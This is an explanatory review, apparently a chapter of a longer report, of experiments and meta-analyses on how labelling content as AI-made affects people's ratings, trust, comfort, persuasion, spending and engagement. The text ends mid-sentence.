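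Of the 9,152 people who named a favourite picture and had judged its origin, 76.6% thought a human had made it, compared with 54.6% of the other readers who judged the same pictures. The gap was 22.1 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for how often each person called pictures human and how human each picture looked to readers in general. It was almost the same for favourites that AI had made (21.8 points) and favourites that people had made (22.4), so readers were not simply recognising good human art.

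Even among the readers who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those who did believed that a person had made it. Among the readers most positive about AI art, 60% chose an AI-made favourite, and 56% of those who did believed that a person had made it.

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, which would mean the label penalty applies even when people are only guessing. Or they may enjoy the picture and conclude that only a person could have made it. Some other impression, such as a sense that the picture had a purpose, could also raise both enjoyment and the belief that a person made it. The test cannot separate these explanations because neither the enjoyment nor the belief was randomly assigned. Readers also named their favourite at the end, so some may have chosen only from pictures they had already judged to be made by a person.

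A reanalysis of Porter and Machery's poetry experiment looked at the reverse order, since its 230 participants rated each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point of rated quality, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess "human", even though the AI poems scored higher on average (5.30 against 4.18 out of 7). But people may already have suspected an AI while reading, and that suspicion could have affected their ratings.

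In the same data, poems that people took to be human scored 0.89 points higher than poems they took to be AI-made. When the researchers told other participants who the author was, the human label raised scores by 0.81 points. So beliefs about authorship can produce a gap of that size, but this doesn't prove they did so among the people who were guessing. Researchers could test this by changing people's enjoyment of a picture through something unrelated, such as their mood, and then asking who made it.

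The test also raises the possibility that a label does the most damage to AI work that people already love and have assumed is human. Label experiments rarely examine this, and the test did not measure reactions to labels.

### What people will pay

The penalty can look very large when people estimate prices without having to buy anything. In the last experiment by Horton and colleagues, with 527 people, the AI label cut the estimated value of a painting by 62%.

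For *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown. They recruited 654 Americans, who read about Brown and then started the story. Half were told that ChatGPT had written it, and the rest were left to believe it was Brown's. The story broke off partway through, and readers stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text, to read the ending. The researchers then drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave up the random amount and read on. Readers had no reason to understate their offer, because it determined only whether they got the ending, not how much they gave up.

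The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but it did not significantly change how much money or work readers offered or how long they spent reading. Average offers differed by 0.2 cents (1.1%) in money and 0.04 minutes (1.7%) in work, and reading time differed by about 2%. Even the 37% of readers who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so, although those who saw the AI label rated the story 0.5 standard deviations lower.

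This is good evidence against a large effect on payment but weaker evidence against a small one. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, which was 27% of the average offer. If the ratings caused that difference, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should cost

0.28 × 4.8 ≈ 1.3 cents

An experiment with 654 people could easily miss such a small change, and Abel and Johnson could rule out only effects larger than 0.18 standard deviations. They also asked for offers after people had read half the story, so the results don't show whether a label would stop someone from starting it or from buying a labelled book.

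In a similar test within one of their experiments, Raj and colleagues offered 864 readers the chance to give up a 10-cent bonus for another piece of writing. The label made no significant difference to how many accepted. However, the plain AI label didn't reliably reduce the writing's appeal in that experiment either, so it is not a strong test of whether lower ratings reduce spending.

### Human art next to AI art

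Labelling AI art can also raise the standing of human art. In an experiment with 789 people, Horton and colleagues showed two paintings in a row and varied only the labels. The averages for the second painting were:

| Label on the first painting | Label on the second painting | Creativity of the second | Estimated value of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 4.62 | $148 |
| AI | Human | 4.85 | $153 |
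| Human | AI | 4.24 | $112 |

People rated a painting labelled as human-made 0.23 points more creative when they saw it after an AI-labelled painting than after another human-labelled one. That gain was about 60% of the 0.38 points the same painting lost when it was labelled as AI-made. Horton and colleagues replicated the gain with a wider range of pictures and 709 people who matched the US population. Creativity ratings rose from 4.95 to 5.14 (d of about 0.17).

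The evidence that human artists would earn more is weaker. In the larger experiment, the estimated value of the human-labelled painting rose from $133 to $168 when people saw it after an AI-labelled one, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. The paintings that gained also had an explicit human label, so these results don't show whether an unlabelled painting would gain in the same way through implied authenticity.

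How much credit an artist gets for work made with AI also depends on what people compare it with. People attributed 54% of the effort in a collaborative painting to the human artist when they saw it after a painting labelled as AI-made, but only 37% when they saw it after one labelled as human-made.

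## Do AI labels weaken messages of comfort, news and persuasion?

An AI label makes comforting words less comforting and makes news seem slightly less accurate. In the main experiment on persuasion, the label did not measurably change how much a written argument changed people's opinions. Researchers can measure both how people rate a labelled message and whether it still helps them feel better, learn something or make up their minds.

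### Comfort

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked 501 people to record a description of a complicated situation in their lives. Some then got a written reply from another participant, and the rest got one from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which the researchers had prompted to respond with empathy and at the length of a typical human reply. Each person read, truthfully or falsely, that the reply came from a human or from Bing Chat. 456 people then rated their replies, mainly on how "heard" they felt, such as whether they felt understood, validated and cared for.

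Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard, and the AI label cancelled the gain. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page that reanalyses the experiment's public data, gives these differences on seven-point scales:

| What people rated | Effect of AI writing the reply | Effect of the AI label | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
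| Being understood by the responder | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

The last column estimates how a truthfully labelled AI reply compares with a truthfully labelled human one. Adding the two effects is reasonable because the label hurt both kinds of reply about equally. By this estimate, people who know who wrote the reply feel about as heard by the chatbot as by a stranger. The label reduced the sense of connection most and the reply's perceived accuracy least. Readers can check whether a reply sums up their problem correctly, but they have to go by who wrote it to judge whether anyone cared.

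The label's effect on feeling heard is d = 0.49. About 64% of the time, a randomly chosen person who believed a human had replied would feel more heard than one who believed a chatbot had. This effect is larger than the 0.28 for medical advice. But here too nobody saw an unlabelled reply, and part of the gap may be gratitude to a person who seemed to have taken the trouble to write.

Later work has mostly confirmed the penalty. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) found it across replies of varying lengths, delays and language models. It came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feelings and care. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* reports that the project comprised nine studies with more than 6,000 people, who found identical AI-written replies more supportive when they believed a person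 had written them. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's at once.

Some of Rubin's participants suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped write a reply credited to a human, and they rated that reply less empathic. The suspicion may have lowered their ratings, or a reply that felt flat may have made them suspicious. Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI outperformed humans only when it was labelled as human.

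The label seems to matter less to onlookers. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, showed people short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a human. The human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten writers in one experiment (197 people) and from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line in another (247 people). In each, about half the participants saw true labels and the rest saw none. Both groups rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate. But they were judging comfort meant for someone else, so they had less reason to want it to come from a person.

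### Choosing who gives the comfort

Outside experiments, people usually decide whom to turn to before they have read any reply. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) examines that decision in four studies. In the first three, people imagined situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had just died. For each one, they chose a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", then read and rated a reply that came from that source. They made 16 or 20 choices. In the fourth study, people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each, knowing they would later receive real replies to two.

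| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices for the human | AI's lead in rated empathy (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults online | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | Selected writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 adults online, own situations | Strangers online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

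(The first study's rating also covers feeling comforted and connected.)

The preference for humans was consistent but mild, since people still chose AI about four times in ten. In the fourth study, 48% of people chose the human for most of their situations, 26% mostly chose AI, and the rest split their choices evenly.

AI's higher ratings are harder to interpret because people rated only the replies they had chosen, and they may have picked AI for the situations they thought suited it. AI's lead was also much smaller when the human replies came from selected writers than when they came from student assistants, so it depends on the quality of the human replies. In all four studies, people thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies, which fits poorly with the idea that people prefer human comfort because it visibly takes effort.

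Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, found that a message of support comforted people more when they thought it came from AI than from a person. They put 600 American workers through a simulation in which a supervisor was rude to them for arriving late. Participants wrote about it to a coworker or to an AI system, and both groups then heard the same recorded message of support. Those who thought it came from AI felt less anxious afterwards (3.19 against 3.73 out of 5, d = 0.57) and less stressed (2.97 against 3.39, d = 0.37). They were also less worried about what the supporter thought of them, which seemed to explain part of the benefit. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, the gap in anxiety was smaller (d = 0.30), and it made little difference whether the human supporter was a coworker or a stranger on a hotline.

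This need not contradict Yin's result, because Yin and colleagues asked whether people felt understood, while Raveendhran and Foulk asked how bad they still felt. Someone can feel less cared for by a machine and also less judged by it. Participants in the simulation also knew who they were writing to before they wrote, so the label may have changed how they told the story. Both simulations date from 2021, before ChatGPT. They concerned a minor upset and measured feelings straight afterwards, so they are poor evidence about grief or long-term support.

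### News

AI labels weaken news headlines only slightly, as one might expect, since a headline's truth doesn't depend on who wrote it. But they weaken true headlines as well as false ones.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, nearly 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. Each appeared either in its original wording or in a version that ChatGPT had written from the article. Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they would be to share them. Some participants saw no labels, and others saw AI labels that were complete, incomplete or partly wrong. Another group saw a "false" label on every false headline but no AI labels.

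The AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points and the "false" label by 9.33, so people did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". But the AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, and it lowered ratings of human-written headlines that were wrongly labeled about as much as those of AI-written ones. The lower ratings matter most for accurate content that people would benefit from believing, such as science posts and public health messages.

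As with comfort, the label roughly offset the AI text's advantage, so a truthfully labelled AI headline was rated about as accurate as an unlabelled human one. People who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a six-point scale, and the label lowered the rating of ChatGPT's versions by 0.21 points. The drop in willingness to share (0.12 points) could have been chance. Willingness averaged only 2.29 out of 6, which left little room for it to fall.

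Altay and Gilardi also looked for side effects and found none. Unlabelled headlines did not become more credible when others carried AI labels, which is evidence against implied authenticity in news. The labels did not change trust in news or journalists either.

Their other experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, tested what people think the label means. Some participants got no explanation of "AI-generated", and others read one of three definitions before they saw any headlines:

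| Explanation of the label | Change in ratings compared with no label (6-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |
| A journalist chose the topic and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources | No significant change |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant change |

Without an explanation, people reacted as though a machine had done everything. When they learned that a journalist had been involved, the penalty disappeared. In the fiction experiments by Raj and colleagues, however, readers marked down a story written with AI's help as much as one credited to AI alone. News readers may mainly want to know that someone checked the facts, while fiction readers may want a person to have written the words. The explanations probably worked better in the news study than they would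 on a real platform, because participants had to answer a question about them before going on.

Both headline experiments used paid online volunteers, who may not react as the wider public does. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, instead drew 3,861 adults from a British panel recruited by randomly sampling postal addresses. In mid-2024, participants read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The other half saw no label.

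| Outcome | Effect of the label | Scale | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | −0.163 | 5 points | No (p < 0.001) |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | −0.096 | 4 points | Unlikely (p < 0.01) |
| Support for the policy | −0.022 | 5 points | Yes (p = 0.62) |
| Concern about misinformation online | −0.014 | 5 points | Yes (p = 0.74) |

The drop in perceived accuracy is about 4% of the scale, close to the effect on headlines. The penalty was 0.160 points smaller among a random half of the sample who had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI, which implies a penalty of about 0.08 for them and 0.24 for the other half. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, so this result deserves some caution, but it suggests that unfamiliarity accounts for part of the penalty. If so, the penalty may have shrunk since 2024.

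The result for policy support is fairly precise. A p-value of 0.62 on an effect of −0.022 implies a standard error of about 0.044 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to +0.06, so the label is unlikely to have lowered support by more than about 3% of the scale. The experiment can't show whether the article had any influence for the label to remove, because everyone read an article and the experiment did not record their support beforehand.

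### Persuasion

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured opinions before and after people read a message. They recruited 1,601 Americans in 2024 and gave each an AI-written message about one of four policies: geoengineering, importing prescription drugs, paying college athletes, or making social media platforms liable for what users post. They chose little-discussed policies so that people would be open to persuasion, and they corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. A third of participants read that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", a third read that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest saw no author.

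The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. No group went without a message, so some of that shift may come from asking people the same question twice, but this should affect all three groups equally. The differences between the labels were:

| Comparison | Difference in opinion change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
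| AI label against no label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |

Neither difference is significant. Inattention can't explain this, because 94.6% of people given the AI label believed it. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

The experiment rules out the possibility that the AI label removed most of a message's influence, but the label could still have weakened it somewhat. At the lower end of the interval for the comparison with no label, the AI label would have removed 1.73 of 9.74 points, or about 18%. For the comparison with the human label, the limit is 2.89 points, or about 30%.

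The comparison with the human label also shows signs of a real penalty for the AI label. When Gallegos and colleagues dropped people who had not believed their label, the gap between the two labels grew to 1.82 points (p = 0.063), just short of significance. Among older participants, the AI label did worse by a statistically significant 3.13 points. If these gaps are real, they may partly reflect deference to human experts, as in the advice experiments, since the gap between the AI label and no label stayed at almost exactly zero.

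The label's wording may also have helped the AI, since "Expert AI model" is more flattering than the labels platforms use. A plain "AI-generated" might have done worse. The participants came from an online panel whose members are more familiar with AI text than most people.

### Why ratings can fall while influence holds

Asking people whether a message is accurate prompts them to judge its source, and an AI label gives them a reason to doubt it. Opinions on a policy depend more on the arguments, which readers can weigh for themselves. If a message points out that a drug costs half as much across the border, the point is equally good whether a person or an AI wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their messages remained persuasive despite the labels because they were factual and reasoned. They also cite earlier research showing that people's ratings of political content are a poor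 guide to how much it persuades them.

Settled opinions may also explain why the label did not lower policy support in the British experiment. Wang and colleagues suggest that a label can easily alter interest in a topic because it is an immediate reaction, while support for universal basic income rests on political views that one article hardly changes. If so, the article had too little influence on support for the label to reduce it much.

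The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose that a message loses influence in exact proportion to its lost credibility, and that the label costs it 4%, as the British accuracy ratings might suggest. The loss would then be

0.04 × 9.74 ≈ 0.4 points

on the 100-point scale. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,500 people to detect a gap of 3 points reliably. The sample required grows with the square of the ratio between the two gaps, so detecting 0.4 points would take about

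1,500 × (3/0.4)² ≈ 84,000 people.

A label could therefore lower both a message's ratings and its influence, but an ordinary experiment would detect only the fall in ratings. Such a small loss of influence would matter little for one reader but could add up across an electorate.

None of these experiments shows on its own that a label can lower a message's ratings without reducing its influence. The British experiment found lower ratings but did not establish that the article had persuaded anyone. The American one did establish persuasion, but it found no drop in ratings. That conclusion depends on combining these results with the advice experiments, in which people gave lower ratings but did not act on the advice any less.

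### Harmful messages and helpful ones

These results mean that an AI label is a weak defence against harmful messages. Propaganda that uses facts and reasoned argument would probably keep most of its persuasive effect. Even at the pessimistic end of the comparison with no label, it would keep more than 80%. Labelling a false message as false works far better. For false headlines that ChatGPT wrote, the "false" label lowered ratings by 0.41 points more than the AI label did. An AI label also can't help readers separate good content from bad if it lowers belief in both by the same amount.

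These experiments tested calm, evidence-based text. Gallegos and colleagues expect that labels could matter more if AI persuasion comes to rely on personal appeals, which depend more on the reader's sense of a human on the other side. The comfort experiments support that, since the label's largest negative effect there was on the feeling of connection.

An accurate article on a public policy should persuade about as well with an AI label as without one, but the label may make fewer people want to read further and learn from it. The British participants were less interested in learning more about basic income after seeing the label.

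The benefit of a comforting message is how it makes people feel, so a label that makes them feel less heard reduces that benefit. The loss is tolerable if the alternative is an equally good reply from a stranger, because the chatbot's better wording roughly makes up for it. It is more serious if the label discourages someone with nobody else to ask from asking at all. In the fourth empathy study, 58% of choices went to a human, but the participants could count on getting a human reply.

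## How large is the penalty overall, and does it change real behaviour?

On average, people respond slightly worse to AI than to humans, by about 0.2 standard deviations, but the gap varies so much that in about a third of settings they would probably respond better to the AI. Effects on behaviour also vary widely. Sales fell by about 80% when customers learned at the start of a call that the caller was a chatbot, while an AI label on a news picture made no measurable difference to how many readers asked for the newsletter.

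### The average and the spread around it

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from 172 studies with 76,142 people. The average effect was d = −0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14), where a minus sign means that people responded worse to AI. As in the worked example at the start, the human would come out ahead about 56% of the time.

The confidence interval shows how precisely the studies locate the average. It doesn't show what to expect in a new setting, because the true effect differs from one setting to the next. The prediction interval, which allows for those differences, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. It is this wide because the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If they follow a bell curve centred on −0.21, the share of settings in which people respond better to the AI is

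1 − Φ(0.21/0.5) = 1 − Φ(0.42) ≈ 0.34

or about one in three. By the same reasoning, the penalty is larger than 0.5 in about 28% of settings. Anyone using the average to predict how people will react to one particular product could easily get even the direction wrong.

Zehnle and colleagues also compared groups of studies to see where the penalty was larger:

| Type of study | Number of effects | Average effect (d) |
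|---|---|---|
| AI compared with a human expert | 355 | −0.27 |
| AI compared with a non-expert | 83 | 0.01 |
| AI performs worse than the human | 28 | −0.53 |
| AI performs as well as the human | 102 | −0.23 |
| AI performs better than the human | 35 | −0.11 (could be zero) |
| AI acts largely on its own | 351 | −0.28 |
| AI has limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 (could be zero) |

The AI's performance explains only part of the penalty. People still responded worse to an AI that did the job as well as a person. When the AI did better than a person, the interval around the average runs from about −0.31 to 0.09, so at best people slightly preferred the AI. For 275 of the 440 effects, participants were not told how well the AI performed and had to guess.

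The non-expert result supports the suspicion from the advice experiments that much of the apparent penalty for AI is extra credit given to doctors or other professionals. A labelling rule doesn't give anyone that credit, so the penalty it causes is probably smaller than −0.27. The autonomy result agrees with the headline experiments, where human involvement removed the penalty, but not with the fiction experiments, where it made no difference.

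These studies are limited as evidence about labels. Nearly all compared an AI with a human, and often the two did different things or participants only imagined them. Few gave people identical content and changed only the notice. Most participants also had little or no experience of ChatGPT, because OpenAI released it in November 2022 and the newest study appeared in 2023.

### When people prefer the AI

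Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain the spread. They pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 people. They proposed that people choosing between an AI and a human consider whether the AI seems more capable than a person at the task and whether the task calls for personal treatment. Under this capability–personalization framework, people should prefer the AI only when it seems more capable and personal treatment seems unnecessary.

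To test the idea, a group of coders rated the tasks in the studies on both questions. Where both conditions held, people preferred the AI (d = 0.27). Elsewhere they preferred the human (d = −0.50). The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate averages for the four combinations, here after Qin and colleagues had removed eight outliers:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
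|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Failing both conditions was no worse than failing one. A better AI therefore does little to win people over if they feel the task needs someone who understands their case. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or working out the period of a painting. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even though AI does these at least as well as people, because they want the answer to fit them personally. People can also disagree about the same task. A recruiter may see sorting job applications as impersonal, while the applicants see it as very personal.

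The framework reconciles some seemingly contradictory results. Logg and colleagues found that people trusted an algorithm more than they trusted other people when guessing a stranger's weight, a task with the same right answer for everyone. The penalties appeared for medical advice and comfort, where people want someone to consider their own situation.

The framework still leaves much unexplained. Even among tasks that met both conditions, the effects had a standard deviation of 0.31 around the average of 0.27, which implies that people would prefer the human in about one such setting in five. The coders' ratings are also a weak point, because common beliefs about what machines are good at may have shaped both the ratings and the participants' preferences. If so, the framework partly predicts one set of opinions from another. It did, however, do better than sorting tasks by how analytical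 or emotional they were, which did not significantly predict where people would prefer AI in Qin and colleagues' analysis.

The listed studies run up to 2022 and cover job interviews, driverless cars and restaurant robots. Many measured whether people wanted a machine to do something to or for them. A labelled article, by contrast, is already finished, and readers can judge whether it meets their needs.

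### Where the syntheses disagree about behaviour

Two other meta-analyses also found a small average penalty. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effects from 119,358 people and found an average of d = −0.15. The middle half of the effects ran from −0.43 to 0.26. Acceptance was 0.48 higher when people saw the AI as more capable than humans, and 0.34 lower when the AI carried out a decision instead of giving advice. It was also about 0.2 lower for tasks that involved moral judgement, and for tasks that involved sensitive personal data.

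The largest synthesis is by Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, who gathered 943 effects from 327 studies of customers dealing with robots, chatbots and algorithms. They report a correlation, r = −0.127. For two groups of equal size, this converts to

d = 2r/√(1 − r²) = −0.254/0.992 ≈ −0.26

This is higher than the other averages, perhaps partly because Gelbrich and colleagues adjusted their correlations upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires.

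The overall averages are therefore close, although the three teams drew on much of the same literature and so don't count as three independent confirmations. They differ more on whether people act on their dislike:

| Synthesis | Overall (d) | Behaviour (d) | What counts as behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zehnle and colleagues | −0.21 | −0.14 (could be zero) | Measured behaviour, 67 effects |
| Li and colleagues | −0.15 | −0.17 | Intentions, choices and first use, 160 effects |
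| Gelbrich and colleagues | −0.26 | −0.03 to −0.08 (could be zero) | What people did, such as choosing or buying, 92 effects |

Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but choose them and buy from them as if they were human. Li and colleagues found no difference in acceptance between attitudes and behaviour in a simple comparison. After they adjusted for features of the AI, the task and the participants, acceptance was 0.27 lower in behaviour than in attitudes.

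The two syntheses probably conflict partly because they define behaviour differently. Li and colleagues counted intentions as behaviour. Gelbrich and colleagues, in the larger synthesis, separated intentions from actions and found a clear penalty for intentions (r between −0.12 and −0.22) but almost none for actions.

That near-zero result is imprecise. For behaviour towards the company, such as buying, Gelbrich and colleagues had 24 effects, with an average of r = −0.014, a standard error of 0.052 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.09. The lower end is equivalent to a d of about −0.23, so a penalty in behaviour nearly as large as the overall average penalty is still possible.

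Qin and colleagues found that where people preferred the AI, the preference was stronger in their attitudes than in their behaviour. Behaviour may move less than opinion whether people like AI or not. This would fit the earlier experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's advice on charitable giving far above a person's but gave no more as a result.

### Missing studies and study design

A pooled average can mislead if researchers publish striking results but not dull ones. Li and colleagues checked for this in several ways and found little sign of it. If small studies were published only when they found an effect, less precise studies would report different effects from more precise ones. Gelbrich and colleagues tested for this and found no such pattern.

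These checks are only mildly reassuring. Several of them look for a lopsided scatter of results, which is hard to spot because differences between settings account for more than 90% of the variation in this literature. Another check, the fail-safe N, estimates how many unpublished null results would cancel the finding. It is based on the assumption that the missing studies average zero, when they might favour AI. Li and colleagues also included only journals and conferences in the top half of their fields by impact factor, which excluded the outlets where unremarkable results tend to appear. Qin and colleagues' tests of study quality are more useful. When they dropped the studies that scored below the median for practices such as preregistration and attention checks, people still preferred AI where both conditions held (0.23) and humans in the other three cases (−0.39 to −0.67).

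The size of the penalty depends heavily on how researchers set up the comparison. In the data that Zehnle and colleagues collected, it was −0.38 in studies where each person responded to both the AI and the human, and −0.19 where each person saw only one. A social media feed that mixes labelled and unlabelled posts is closer to the first design, and an emailed report with a disclosure line at the bottom is closer to the second.

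Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that the penalty shrinks as studies become more lifelike, but their evidence for this is weak. The effect was smaller in studies with real incentives (−0.16, against −0.22 without) and with behavioural measures (−0.14, against −0.23 with other measures), but each difference could be due to chance. It was no smaller in field settings (−0.25, against −0.21 elsewhere). Only 21 of their 440 effects came from the field, and Li and colleagues had only 7 real-world effects out of 287, so individual experiments are better evidence of real behaviour.

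### A sales call and a cooperation game

The largest effect on behaviour comes from a field experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*. The experiment randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, the customers were from a financial services company, and the researchers varied whether and when they learned that the caller was a chatbot.

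When nobody told the customers, the chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation began cut the purchase rate by 79.7%. The chatbot that had outsold inexperienced workers four to one would then sell about

4 × (1 − 0.797) ≈ 0.8

times as much as they did. Customers who knew were curt, ended their calls sooner and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The result held after the researchers allowed for people who didn't answer or who hung up.

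This experiment comes closer to testing a disclosure rule than most of the studies in the meta-analyses, because it compares the same chatbot with and without a notice. But it measured purchases and did not establish whether buyers were better off, so the fall in sales isn't necessarily a loss to customers. Those who heard no notice probably thought a person was calling, and some of the extra sales may have depended on that mistake. An unexpected sales call is also easy to refuse, so the notice may have given people a quick reason to do what many wanted to do anyway. The fall was smaller when the disclosure came later and among customers with previous experience of AI.

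In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested a case where rejecting the machine did leave people worse off. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Some participants played with another person and some with a bot that learned as it played. About half of each group got true information about their partner and the rest got false information.

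Players cooperated in 46% of decisions with bots and 41% with humans, mainly because cooperation between humans broke down over time. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to eliminate the bots' advantage. Players who cooperated more also earned more (a correlation of 0.58 among those playing with bots), so this prejudice reduced their earnings.

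The penalty was not reliable in the first round. It appeared in the second and third, regardless of the partner's earlier moves, and lasted through all 50 rounds, so experience of a cooperative bot did not remove it. The bot's learning made things worse, because as its partners defected more, its estimate of future payoffs fell and it became less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Telling another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human made no difference.

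In both experiments, people learned who their partner was before they had anything to judge, and then had to deal with that partner directly. Someone who sees a label under a finished picture can already judge the picture and doesn't have to deal with the AI that made it.

### Likes and clicks

The best evidence from a social media platform comes from TikTok. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared audience responses to posts before and after TikTok required creators to disclose AI-generated content. The data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. The later version of the paper adds eight preregistered experiments, and Carney and colleagues conclude from the TikTok data and the experiments that disclosure lowers engagement.

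Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports a 7% to 8% fall in likes, citing the version in the Journal of Consumer Research. That is about a tenth of the relative fall in the sales experiment, but creators who depend on reach would notice it. The TikTok data alone can't show that the label caused the fall, because creators choose what to make and sometimes what to disclose, and a platform may show labelled posts to fewer or different people. The experiments avoid those problems because the researchers decided who saw a label, though a "like" in a survey has no consequences and nobody else sees it.

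Two smaller experiments also found a penalty. In *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, 325 people in the first experiment and 371 in the second viewed Instagram profiles labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen reports in *AI labels reduce social media engagement* that people engaged less with both kinds of AI content, most of all when the post tried to create an emotional connection.

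Marketers often cite a fall of 2.23 percentage points in click-through, the share of viewers who click on an ad, when ads disclose the use of AI. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* traces the figure to *Is that your best effort?*, an article by Koli Patil and Rice in the Journal of Business Research in June 2026. The article reports eight studies, some using data from Meta and some experimental. The disclosure made people think that less effort had gone into the ad and that the product was worse. The penalty was larger for handmade products and smaller when the ad stressed the efficiency of machines.

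The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, gave a more dramatic figure in August 2026, when it argued against labels on AI use that poses no risk of deception. MediaPost's *IAB: AI Labeling Cuts Clickthroughs By A Third* (2026) reports a proportional fall, whereas the 2.23 points are an absolute one. A fall of 2.23 points is a third of a click rate of 6.7%, but about three-quarters of a rate of 3%. The IAB's figure is also harder to check, because it circulates without a starting rate or a named study. To estimate a label's cost from either number, an advertiser needs to know the usual click rate for that kind of ad.

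By contrast, Hanson, Carlson and Pressler describe four studies in which ads that made the use of AI obvious increased engagement, although the effects on advertising were mixed overall. They discuss the studies on the JAR Inside the Research Podcast, in *When "AI" in an Ad Helps… and When It Hurts*. Those ads included ones with obviously artificial imagery as well as ones with disclosures, so the gain may come from the novelty of the pictures and be weak evidence about labels.

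### A news picture with and without a label

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,870 British adults. Everyone read the same real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The picture was either the original agency photograph or a closely matched image made with OpenAI's DALL·E, and each appeared with or without a caption giving its source. Readers chose whether to receive the site's weekly newsletter, then said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

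| Picture and caption | Thought the picture was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no caption | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no caption | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Neither the AI image nor the label reliably changed sign-ups. Nearly half of the people shown the label still said that the image was not AI-generated. They had time to notice the label, since readers spent more than a minute and a half on the page on average.

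The experiment rules out a large effect of the label but not one like the fall on TikTok. There were about 718 readers in each group, so the standard error of the difference between the two AI-image groups is

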